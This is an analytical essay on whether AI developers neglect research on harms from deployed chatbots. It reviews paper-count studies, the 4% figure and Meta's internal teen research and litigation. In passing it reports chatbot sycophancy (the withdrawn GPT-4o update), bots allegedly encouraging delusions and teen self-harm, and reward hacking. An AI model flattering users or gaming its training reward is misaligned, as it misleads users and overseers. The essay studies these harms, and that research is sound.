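# Do AI Companies Neglect Research on Harms from the Products They Already Sell?

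## The charge and the terms needed to test it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and publish research on how those models can go wrong. Much of this research concerns *frontier risk*, which is large-scale harm from the most capable present or future models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Critics charge that developers study frontier risk and neglect harms from products people already use. They cite harms such as emotional dependence, manipulation, criminal misuse, and errors in *high-stakes advice*, meaning medical, legal or financial guidance where a mistake can cause serious loss.

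OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a trade-press account that relays Business Insider and puts weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. At that scale, even a rare harm affects many people. If one user in ten thousand were harmed in a given week, that would be 120,000 people. That rate is invented, and finding the real one is a large part of what critics want developers to do.

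### The charge at its strongest

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five AI companies with research from six American universities. It concluded that the companies concentrate on training and testing models before release, and that only 4% of their papers address high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The argument behind the 4% figure is more troubling than the figure itself, but less widely repeated.

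Strauss and colleagues conclude that the firms with the fullest data on live systems have the least incentive to study the resulting harms in public. A developer has its users' conversations, its incident reports and its records of how each version of a model behaved, while outsiders have almost none of this. But the developer also has good reason to keep quiet, since a log that documents manipulation or bias can be used against it in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues also accuse developers of discussing present harms selectively. They say company disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious use, where a user means to do damage, and pass over ordinary commercial use that may do as much. In *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of the work, the AI Disclosures Project added that "lawsuits mount in precisely these neglected areas".

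Research on people whose delusions grew in conversation with a chatbot shows how little data outsiders have. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes two preprints whose researchers analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Some of this research relies on the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation to which people submit their chat logs. It has almost 450 stories, the largest such collection outside a company. Most of the people who submit logs had something go badly wrong, so researchers can use the collection to study how delusions develop, but only a developer could work out how often they do.

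*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) focuses the charge on two harms, addiction and deskilling. Addiction overlaps with *emotional reliance*, which is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other people or daily life. Deskilling is the decline of a person's abilities from handing tasks to a machine. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 for keywords and found both harms "distinctly underplayed" compared with hate speech, violent content, weapons, cybersecurity and factual error.

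The critics are less sure why this happens. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that locates the danger in the model itself. The journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), gives both causes in its abstract. Chalkidis and Søgaard also cite incentives, but they add a more innocent explanation. A filter can catch a slur, whereas dependence has no single offending sentence and may become visible only across many conversations, so it is harder to test for and takes longer to study. They concede that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception. None of these critics observed a company setting its research budget, so the motives remain conjecture.

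### The developers' answer

Developers can answer that the work exists and that critics have looked for it in the wrong place. Companies employ *trust and safety* teams, which set usage rules, detect violations and act on accounts. They publish *system cards*, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards at release. Some carry out *usage studies*, which analyze their own users' conversations. In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, companies pledged in a single sentence to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research and protect children. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces the wording. A pledge is poor evidence of conduct, but it makes it harder for a signatory to claim that it was never responsible for addressing product harms.

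Parts of this answer appear in the critics' own work. Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count, but they acknowledge in a footnote that companies revise their models after user feedback and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). They also discuss Anthropic's reports on criminals who used Claude, and Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations. They argue that these efforts do not go far enough. They say Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but leaves out business customers who use the API, which lets other companies build the model into their software. They also say that companies acknowledge the risk of persuasion in system cards without matching safeguards.

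Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the system cards, which makes their result harder for developers to dismiss. Their test was also lenient, since it counted any discussion of a harm, whether or not the developer had done anything about it. They still found little, which is evidence about the published record up to 2025 but not about work that staff did and never wrote up.

How much a company publishes about its work depends a good deal on which team does it. Research teams publish papers and blog posts, usually with enough detail about their methods for others to dispute the findings. Trust and safety teams publish far less, typically a periodic report with selected cases and totals, because a full account of a detection rule would help people evade it and because the case files contain private conversations. Product teams decide what ships. They compare versions of a chatbot on live users and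 track *engagement*, meaning how often and how long people use it, and the public mostly sees the release notes. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database, which covers both company and university work. That result is as consistent with teams that do the work without publishing it as with teams that are idle.

### Harm after release, research before it

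A *deployment-stage harm* is harm to users or others from an AI product already on sale or in public use. *Pre-deployment research* is the study of a model before release, including alignment training (shaping how the model behaves), interpretability (examining its internal workings) and tests of what it can do. Alignment training, interpretability and red-teaming make up 72% of the safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of the whole field.

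The critics are right that laboratory work leaves things out. A developer's own app may include filters and instructions that another company leaves out when it builds on the same model. Harm can also build up over weeks, which a test of single answers will miss. Mills Rodrigo recounts how Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues sent commercial chatbots scripted messages that imitated people in distress. The chatbots did significantly worse than human therapists and responded appropriately to suicidal thinking only 80% of the time. Moore concluded that simulations were not enough and turned to real chat logs. A script that opens with a person in crisis misses how that person began using the chatbot. In interviews with nine people who had gone through delusional spirals with a chatbot, more than half said they had first used it for productivity and practical work.

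Still, the charge requires a much clearer line between the two stages than exists, as the example of a model that flatters its users shows. Understanding why a model does this requires knowing how developers train a chatbot.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples of good answers. They then train it on human ratings, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model estimates the chance that a person would prefer A as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. The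 developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing it too much from the model it was before this adjustment. In some versions another AI model supplies part of the ratings. This procedure takes account of truth and the user's welfare only to the extent that the raters' choices reflect them.

Suppose a man shows the chatbot his plan to leave a steady job and open a shop. One draft reply is warm and encouraging, and the other points out that his figures do not add up. If raters pick the warm reply 55 times in 100, the reward model learns to score it about 0.2 points higher. Such a slight preference is forgivable in any single comparison, but training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well over a vast number of requests, so the preference can become a consistent pattern in the chatbot's replies. This tendency to agree with or flatter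 the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic.

In the example, the developer introduces the fault during training, before release, when it has hurt nobody, and the man resigns after release. A researcher who studies how ratings produce flattery is doing alignment research on a deployment-stage harm, so the resulting paper is hard to classify. Strauss and colleagues have the same difficulty. They treat alignment as a pre-deployment subject and fault it for overlooking sycophancy. Yet they also use "sycophancy" as a keyword to identify work on deployment-stage risks, and they cite Anthropic's research on it as an example of a company attending to such risks. Each of these choices is defensible on its own, but together they show that whether a study was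 done before or after release is a bad guide to whose harm it might prevent.

It makes more sense to sort research by the harm it measures or reduces. By that rule, some alignment work counts in the developers' favour, and critics should acknowledge that. But the credit is limited, because a laboratory test can establish that a model flatters, but researchers have to study users to learn how many believed the flattery and what they did next.

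### Three meanings of neglect

Critics use "neglect" to mean three different failings, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another.

A developer may do *too little work for the size of the harm*. Showing this requires estimates of the effort (staff, money, computing time, tests) and the harm (how many people are affected, and how badly). Both are hard to get from outside the company. Outsiders use counts of papers to gauge effort and lawsuits to gauge harm because both are public, but a lawsuit is an allegation of injury and doesn't measure how common the injury is. A developer could rebut the complaint by disclosing how many people work on a given harm and what they test, but without some measure of the harm, even knowing that the staff is large would not settle whether the effort is enough.

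A developer may also *study a harm and not publish the results*. The best evidence of this comes from inside the company, through court documents, leaks and the testimony of former employees. Announcements can provide indirect evidence. If a company says a new model halves some bad behaviour, it must have measured that behaviour in the old model, and one can ask when. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be deliberately withholding research for competitive reasons. Prompt publication of unflattering results would count against this complaint. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detection method in full can make it ineffective and users have a claim to privacy. But these reasons justify withholding methods and case files much more than they justify withholding a rate, such as the share of users who show signs of dependence. Counting papers can't distinguish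 a company that studies a harm in secret from one that ignores it, because neither publishes any.

Finally, a developer may *publish a finding and not act on it*. To establish this, one needs to know when the finding appeared, how the product behaved before and after, and whether the company gave a reason for not changing it. Strauss and colleagues offer an example that does not meet this standard. Families had sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Meta then loosened its own rules to allow explicit romantic role-play. That may well have been reckless, but the lawsuits concerned another company's product, so the episode does not show that Meta disregarded its own research. Nor does a change in a product prove that research prompted it, since a court ruling or press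 coverage may have done so.

The remedies also differ. More staff would address a shortage of research but not secrecy. A duty to disclose would make hidden studies public, but it would not produce research that nobody had done or require anyone to fix any problems identified in the studies.

### Four questions for every case

Whether the harm is flattery, dependence, bad advice or fraud, the same four questions can be put to the developer's record.

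- **What did the developer know?** The answer needs a date. Complaints, internal warnings and outside research all count, but only from the day they reached the company; otherwise hindsight does the work.
- **What did it study?** A test of the model in a laboratory and a measurement of what happened to users are both research, and a developer may have plenty of one and none of the other.
- **What did it publish?** Timing and detail matter as much as the fact of publication. A percentage without a method is hard for anyone outside to check.
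- **What did it change?** The change may be to the model, to the product around it or to the rules for its use, and the developer should be able to show whether the harm went down afterwards.

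## Counting what company safety papers study

Outsiders cannot observe a company's research directly, but they can count the papers it publishes. The finding that only 4% of company papers address high-stakes topics comes from such a count. How strong this evidence is depends on which papers the researchers collected and which words they used to identify high-stakes topics.

### How the count works

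Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex misses work that companies post only on their own websites, so the researchers added papers and research posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI sites, but not from Meta's.

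The researchers looked for safety research by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias", "alignment" and "testing", which cut the number of papers roughly in half. An OpenAI language model (the paper gives three different names for it) then read the remaining titles and abstracts and rejected about two thirds, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The 4% comes from a separate keyword search for work on high-stakes matters, which covered all the papers and not only the safety ones.

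Papers often have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. Suppose three people from OpenAI, five from MIT and two from a hospital outside the sample write a study of chatbot users. OpenAI gets 0.3 of a paper, MIT gets 0.5, and the hospital's 0.2 isn't counted. If other papers cite the study 100 times, OpenAI gets 30 citations. Dividing credit this way cuts the company total by about two fifths, to 1,527 papers, and leaves the universities with 3,578. Without it, a university's paper with one OpenAI employee among thirty authors could count as a company's. But it also gives a company less credit for studying users with a university, as OpenAI has done with MIT, than for writing the same paper alone.

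Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. If OpenAI and Anthropic had moved an extra eighth of their papers into high-stakes areas, the 4% company figure would have risen by one percentage point. The figure is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, yet the AI Disclosures Project used OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update to illustrate the pattern.

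### What the 4% is a share of

The search found 67 company papers and 217 university papers in eight areas, or 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. In the table, the counts and the last column, which combines companies and universities, come from Strauss and colleagues. The rates are the counts divided by the two totals.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Share classed as safety research |
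|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 | 55% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Commercial uses | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 94% |

The universities lead mainly because they publish on medicine and misinformation at more than twice the companies' rate. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, the companies publish at twice the universities' rate. On behaviour, which covers flattery, persuasion and addiction, there is almost no difference. With only six papers and sixteen to compare, a handful more would change the result. Hardly anyone in the sample published on the subject, and the counts don't show that companies avoid it more than universities, which have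 no chatbot to sell.

The headline figure is a share of all 1,527 company papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Only 255 of them (about 17%) concern safety, compared with 438 (12%) of the university papers. Even if every company safety paper had dealt with a high-stakes area and no other paper had, the headline figure would have been only 17%.

A more natural measure is the share of the companies' *safety* research that goes to these areas, which can be roughly estimated from the last column of the table. For instance, 55% of the accuracy papers count as safety research, which suggests that about 13 of the companies' 24 do. The same calculation for all eight areas gives about 32 of 255 company papers, or 12%, and about 82 of 438 university papers, or 19%. The paper does not report these estimates. They assume that the pooled percentages hold for each group separately, and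 they count a paper twice if it falls into two areas.

By this calculation, the companies look about three times better than the headline figure suggests, but they still trail the universities. The 4% also overstates their safety research in one way, because more than half of the company papers in high-stakes areas are probably not safety research. For example, a paper on extracting figures from financial reports would count as work in a high-stakes area even if it never mentioned a possible harm.

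The AI Disclosures Project used the wrong denominator when it wrote in its own summary that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. The 96% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a footnote in the paper. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to review the papers on testing and evaluation, and the models classified roughly 15 to 35% of them as dealing substantively with issues after release.

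### What the keywords catch and miss

The list for behaviour consists of variants of "sycophancy" and "persuasion", plus "addictive" and "reward-hacking". Reward-hacking is when a model games the score its developers use to train it, which need not affect any user. The list has no word for loneliness, companionship, attachment or dependence. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioural papers covered addiction or forming relationships. That may be true of the papers they found, but a study of people's relationships with chatbots could be included only if it used one of the listed words.

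*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint OpenAI and MIT trial from March 2025, clearly studies a deployment-stage harm, but its title contains none of the keywords. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, came out in May 2025, after the count had closed. It would not have matched either, because the medical list covers hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, but not "health" alone or "patient".

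Using a language model to classify the papers does not solve the problem either. The OpenAI model sorted the safety papers into eight categories, one of which was for risks after release and included addictiveness, persuasiveness and sycophancy in its definition. But the model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them relatively well cited, under alignment or elsewhere, and the researchers had to use keywords to find them. The choice is understandable for sycophancy, which is relevant both before and after release, but it means that the growth of "alignment" in the researchers' charts includes some work on the harms they consider neglected.

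The cutoff, like the omission of system cards, where companies often report tests of persuasion and other traits, tends to make the count understate companies' research on these harms. The count stops in March 2025, the month before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so it excludes any research that episode may have prompted. The 2026 journal version by Strauss and colleagues still uses the same 9,439 papers and the same cutoff.

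### Other counts, other meanings of safety

Part of the data on OpenAI and Anthropic came from an earlier count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, 24% with interpretability, 13% with robustness (a model's performance on unusual inputs) and 11% with safety evaluations.

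Delaney and colleagues have no category for emotional dependence or bad medical advice because they were looking for research into "safe AI development", which they defined as developing systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. They list reducing risks from systems already in use as a separate kind of research and leave it out. Their percentages therefore don't show that companies ignore product harms. The percentages also stop in mid-2024, so they don't describe the companies today.

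Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the companies' technical documents and also the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences. In 2025 those conferences published about 18,000 papers, of which more than 2,000 concerned safety and ten concerned cognitive and mental health. From 2022 to 2025, they found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. Judging by its title, one of the two is about suggesting breaks to users to sustain their long-term engagement.

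Ten papers in 18,000 is strikingly few, and it is only half a per cent even of the safety papers. But the researchers' search terms for this group cover mental health, cognition, dependence and the loss of skills, and none of their lists include "sycophancy", "persuasion" or "manipulation". A paper on flattery would therefore not count towards the ten, even though the researchers treat a chatbot's agreeableness as one of the things that can make it addictive. They could check the matches in company documents by hand, but not those in thousands of conference papers, and they say they care more about the trend than the exact numbers.

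The count also depends on which conferences it covers. Chalkidis and Søgaard's own review of research on AI addiction cites journals such as *Psychology & Marketing*, *Technology in Society* and the *Asian Journal of Psychiatry*, along with the OpenAI and MIT trial, which they cite as a preprint. None of this work could appear in their conference count. The ten papers are therefore good evidence that machine-learning researchers seldom bring such questions to their own conferences, but much weaker evidence that nobody studies them. The count also includes authors from everywhere, so it does not measure companies' research separately.

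*Whose Safety?* covers the most papers of these studies, 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and defines safety the most narrowly. It counts only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Of the 2,182 papers that fit this definition, only 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 1.1% use data from human participants.

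Under the same scheme, however, research on harms that AI causes to people and groups usually counts as "ethics". A study of discrimination by a system in daily use would therefore normally be excluded from the safety class. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 4.8% use evidence from deployed systems. Combining the two classes, so that the line between them no longer matters, gives about 220 of 6,408 papers, or 3.4%. The most extreme figure therefore depends on how the scheme defines safety, but evidence from real use is scarce even when the classes are combined.

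Outside researchers have so little access to conversation logs that that scarcity may not reflect a lack of interest. It is also weak evidence of how hard the companies themselves are looking.

*Whose Safety?* checked its labels by having a second language model, from a different family, repeat the classification on samples. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, though the agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. One of the researchers then read the titles and abstracts for 131 disagreements on various labels and sided with the original classification in 73% of them. The working paper by Strauss and colleagues reports no comparable check.

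All these counts compare research with other research. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, also used a record of harm. They started with about 460,000 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. From these they extracted 2,863 distinct risks that developers had named, which they compared with 967 risks from academic frameworks and 869 incidents in a public database of AI failures.

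The developers mostly named technical problems such as model limitations, safety issues and bias, which account for more than half of the recorded harms. Academic researchers put more emphasis on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which account for fewer than 15% of incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both groups gave them too little space, and the academics covered fraud and manipulation no better than the developers did.

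Two things limit what we can learn about frontier companies from this comparison. A "developer" on Hugging Face may be a large firm or a student with a small project. The incident database also relies on media reports, which favour dramatic events such as deepfake fraud over gradual harms such as ten thousand people each talking a little less to their friends. Still, Rao and colleagues compare attention to risks with recorded harm, which no comparison between companies and universities does.

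### Papers as a measure of effort

Discrimination is one of the few harms for which we can check whether the number of papers companies publish reflects their effort. Strauss and colleagues conclude that research on ethics and bias now receives attention only from academics. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who read the companies' technical documents, find that discrimination and hate speech have been a main concern in those documents from the beginning. Both findings can be right, because a company can test each new model for bias and report the result in a document that the first study leaves out, while its researchers write papers about something else. The documents do not prove that the testing was any good, but someone who counted only papers would conclude that the companies had more or less stopped working on discrimination.

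Paper counts are also a poor measure of work. A trial that follows nearly 1,000 people for four weeks counts as one paper, or as a fraction of one for each institution that took part, and so does a benchmark that two people put together in a month. Studies of users are slow because researchers must recruit people and then follow them over time, so a team that does only such studies will look unproductive compared with a team that runs tests on models.

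The percentage can change even if the amount of research on harms stays the same. Suppose the companies had withheld half of their 1,272 papers outside safety, perhaps for competitive reasons, but had still released all 67 papers in high-stakes areas. Their total would have dropped to 891 papers, and the percentage would have risen from 4% to about 7.5%. Strauss and colleagues do observe a steep fall in publications between 2023 and 2024 at Google DeepMind, which dominates the company total.

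Publication can also overstate effort. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, but in 52,983 of them the section was the default template, with the requested details never filled in. A frontier company's system card is a more serious document. Still, correcting the paper counts by adding every document that contains the word "risk" could overstate how much work companies do.

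Some of the evidence holds up despite these objections. Several searches using different words and bodies of text all found very little on dependence and the loss of skills, at least in the technical literature up to 2025. There is much less support for the more specific claim that companies neglect such harms *more* than others do. That claim rests on the difference between 4% and 6%, to which the behavioural harms contribute almost nothing.

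### Why the papers cluster where they do

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five causes, which they regard as connected. The first is *regulatory compliance*. Companies attend first to discrimination and illegal content because laws already cover them, and a company that breaks those laws may face fines or lose access to a market. The second is *corporate incentives*. Customers want a product they can trust and feel comfortable with, which gives companies a reason to reduce errors and offensive answers. The third is *tangibility*, which means that slurs are easier to detect than dependence. The fourth is *low-hanging fruit*, or problems for which researchers already have labelled data and can expect quick progress. These suit both academics who need publications and companies that want to build trust early. The fifth is *academic research capture*. Industry has the money, the computing power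 and much of the talent, so universities end up working on industry's questions.

The figures best fit a mild version of the commercial explanation, in which research that improves the product gets funded more easily and nobody needs to have suppressed a study. Accuracy is the one sizeable area in which companies publish at a higher rate than universities, and they have a commercial reason to study it, since a chatbot that invents facts is hard to sell to a law firm. Delaney and colleagues note that human feedback, the largest category in their count, began as a safety technique but turned out to make models more helpful to users, so companies would have had reason to pursue it even without any concern for safety. Companies have less commercial reason to study dependence, because a remedy might reduce the use of the product.

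Strauss and colleagues' other proposed cause, a preoccupation with existential risk, is harder to find in the papers. If worry about catastrophe had displaced research on everyday harm, one would expect more research on catastrophe. In the 2024 count by Delaney and colleagues, three of the 80 company papers dealt with models that seek power, one with models deliberately built to misbehave, and none with controlling AI systems that their developer does not trust. *Whose Safety?* found that only 28 of 2,182 papers dealt with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

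The critics reply that many people work on alignment or interpretability because they fear a loss of control, even when their papers don't mention extinction. Strauss and colleagues trace both alignment and evaluation research back to the philosophy of existential risk. If they are right, most of the field's output stems from that worry. But a paper on human feedback could come from an author who fears catastrophe or from one who wants a more useful chatbot, and we cannot determine which by counting papers by subject.

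Universities published on behavioural harms about as rarely as the companies did, and any explanation also has to account for this. Commercial incentives do not apply to universities directly, so the argument relies heavily on capture by industry. But difficulty and lack of data would produce the same pattern without any capture. Comparing academics who depend on industry for money or computing power with academics who do not would be one way to separate these explanations. If capture is the main cause, the independent group should publish noticeably more on dependence and persuasion. If the subject is just hard to study from outside, both groups should publish equally little.

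## Meta's internal research on teenagers as a precedent

A count of published papers misses any study that a company keeps private. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several such studies on its users' well-being, and they later became public through a leak and many lawsuits. The case matters for chatbots because AI developers may have learned from it that measuring harm creates evidence for people who sue, and that the safest course for a company may be to measure less.

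### What the Instagram slides measured

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series that relied on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Several were slide presentations in which company researchers told colleagues what teenagers had said about Instagram. According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), Facebook (now Meta) had publicly and consistently played down the app's negative effects on teenagers, and had not shared the research with academics or lawmakers who asked for it.

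The best-known line was a slide headline: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure described girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not all teenage girls. Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered questions about body image, according to the notes in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, because the survey randomly assigned each person to one of six questions and then to one further set. If 150 girls had been a random sample, a result of one in three would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. With 25 girls in each country, the margin for a single country would be about 18 points.

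Facebook noted on its slides about teenagers that a survey of Instagram users alone allows no comparison with teenagers who don't use the app, and that the results rested entirely on participants' own perceptions. A girl who says Instagram made her feel worse is estimating how she would have felt without it. She may blame the app for a bad term at school, or fail to notice an effect that built up slowly. This was the main problem with the research, and bigger samples would not have solved it. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, Digital Wellbeing's collection of the leaked slides, includes a survey of 50,590 people in ten countries about comparing one's appearance with other people's, but it also relied on participants' own perceptions.

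Facebook's reply emphasized these limits. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, accused the newspaper of mischaracterizing the work. Raychoudhury released two of the presentations with notes on each slide and argued that the original readers had understood the limitations. One slide reported that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Facebook added a note to that slide and several others that the research did not evaluate causal claims, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*.

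Facebook was right about the statistics, but its own researchers had made a causal claim by writing "we make" before any journalist saw the slides. According to the Wall Street Journal, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May 2021 that research he had seen suggested the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". The evidence in the slides was too weak to establish that either. The slides are much better evidence of what Facebook's researchers were telling their colleagues than of Instagram's effect on teenagers.

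Some of the research did lead to product tests. In 2019 the company began Project Daisy, which hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper on the internal documents, describes the aim as relieving teenagers' stress about likes, though the documents also suggested that the company wanted to improve its reputation. The Journal reported that the pilot did not improve overall well-being. Instagram later made hiding likes optional, which was defensible given that disappointing result.

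### Project Mercury

Having some people stop using a social network is a better way to find out how it affects them. In 2019, Meta began a project called Mercury to study how its apps affected polarization, news habits, well-being and daily social life, according to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*. In 2020, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

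The public knows about Mercury because US school districts obtained documents about it for their lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the districts allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the result, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One employee objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Firstpost reports that another employee, in a message included in the filings, compared keeping quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies. Legal Reader reports that the plaintiffs also claim Meta never disclosed the result and lied to Congress about what it knew.

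Meta said it stopped the research because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. It may have been, since participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. A week is also short, and the quoted result concerns Facebook users in general, not teenagers on Instagram. Outsiders cannot tell how much the study showed without knowing the size of the effect or the number of participants.

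But these limitations are reasons to run a better study, or to publish this one and explain them. If the plaintiffs are right that Meta did neither, Mercury is a closer match than the Instagram slides to the complaint that companies study harms and withhold the results, because its design was at least capable of detecting an effect.

### What happened in court

By May 2026, more than 3,300 lawsuits over social media addiction were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court there, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Two of the cases against Meta had reached verdicts in March.

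In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users. In August, after a second phase of the case without a jury, a judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. The combined $942 million is about six days' profit for Meta, based on the 2025 profit of about $60 billion reported in CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

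The other jury, in Los Angeles, found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She won $3 million in damages plus $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

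Meta settled several later cases. In May it settled with a Kentucky school district before trial. In August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, it settled with nearly every US state. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) puts the payment at less than $13 billion over ten years, rising to more than $17 billion if Google and TikTok accept similar restrictions and also pay. The states in the trial had sought roughly $200 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to limit teenagers' time on its apps and to hide like counts from them by default.

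In October Meta also settled with two teenagers whose claims were due to be tried in Los Angeles, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The same month, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech.

EPIC, a privacy organization, says the states' case relied heavily on Meta's internal studies and messages, obtained through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. When the settlement was announced, Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said Meta's own research had "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", as News From The States reports. The Instagram surveys could not confirm this, and a company's lawyers might reasonably worry that an opponent will make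 a tentative finding sound much firmer.

Some of the damaging evidence came from routine business data rather than research into harm. In the first Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer showed a 2015 email estimating that four million children under 13 were using Instagram, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the large platforms. Another trial document showed that only 1.1% of teenage users had used the existing daily time limit (The Indian Express, *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*). A company that counts its users and checks whether they use its features will produce documents like these even if it never studies anyone's mental health.

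### Does research create liability?

The argument is that studying harm creates legal risk. A study leaves documents that plaintiffs can demand, and these may show that the company knew about a danger. That would help plaintiffs argue that the company was careless or that its public reassurances were deceptive. A company that never runs the study has no such documents to hand over, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage this research.

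Events at Meta support much of this. State attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021, two months after the leak, on the basis that Meta had knowingly failed to address Instagram's possible harms (Fitton, 2022). Less than five years later, Meta agreed to pay the states billions of dollars. But it is harder to show that Meta responded by doing less research.

Mercury is poor evidence for that last step. Meta stopped it before the Facebook Files and these trials, and the reason quoted from its internal documents was about media coverage of the company. A company may bury a result because it fears bad publicity, even if it doesn't expect a lawsuit.

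Some research on teenagers continued with Meta's cooperation after 2021. The Center for Open Science's *Meta Participant FAQ* describes a program in which Meta shares teenagers' Instagram data with outside researchers, with consent that participants can withdraw. The program gives outside researchers real access, but it does not show whether Meta's own researchers remained free to study questions that were awkward for the company. A fall in the number of visible studies would not show this either, because a company can route sensitive work through its lawyers and try to keep it confidential under legal privilege.

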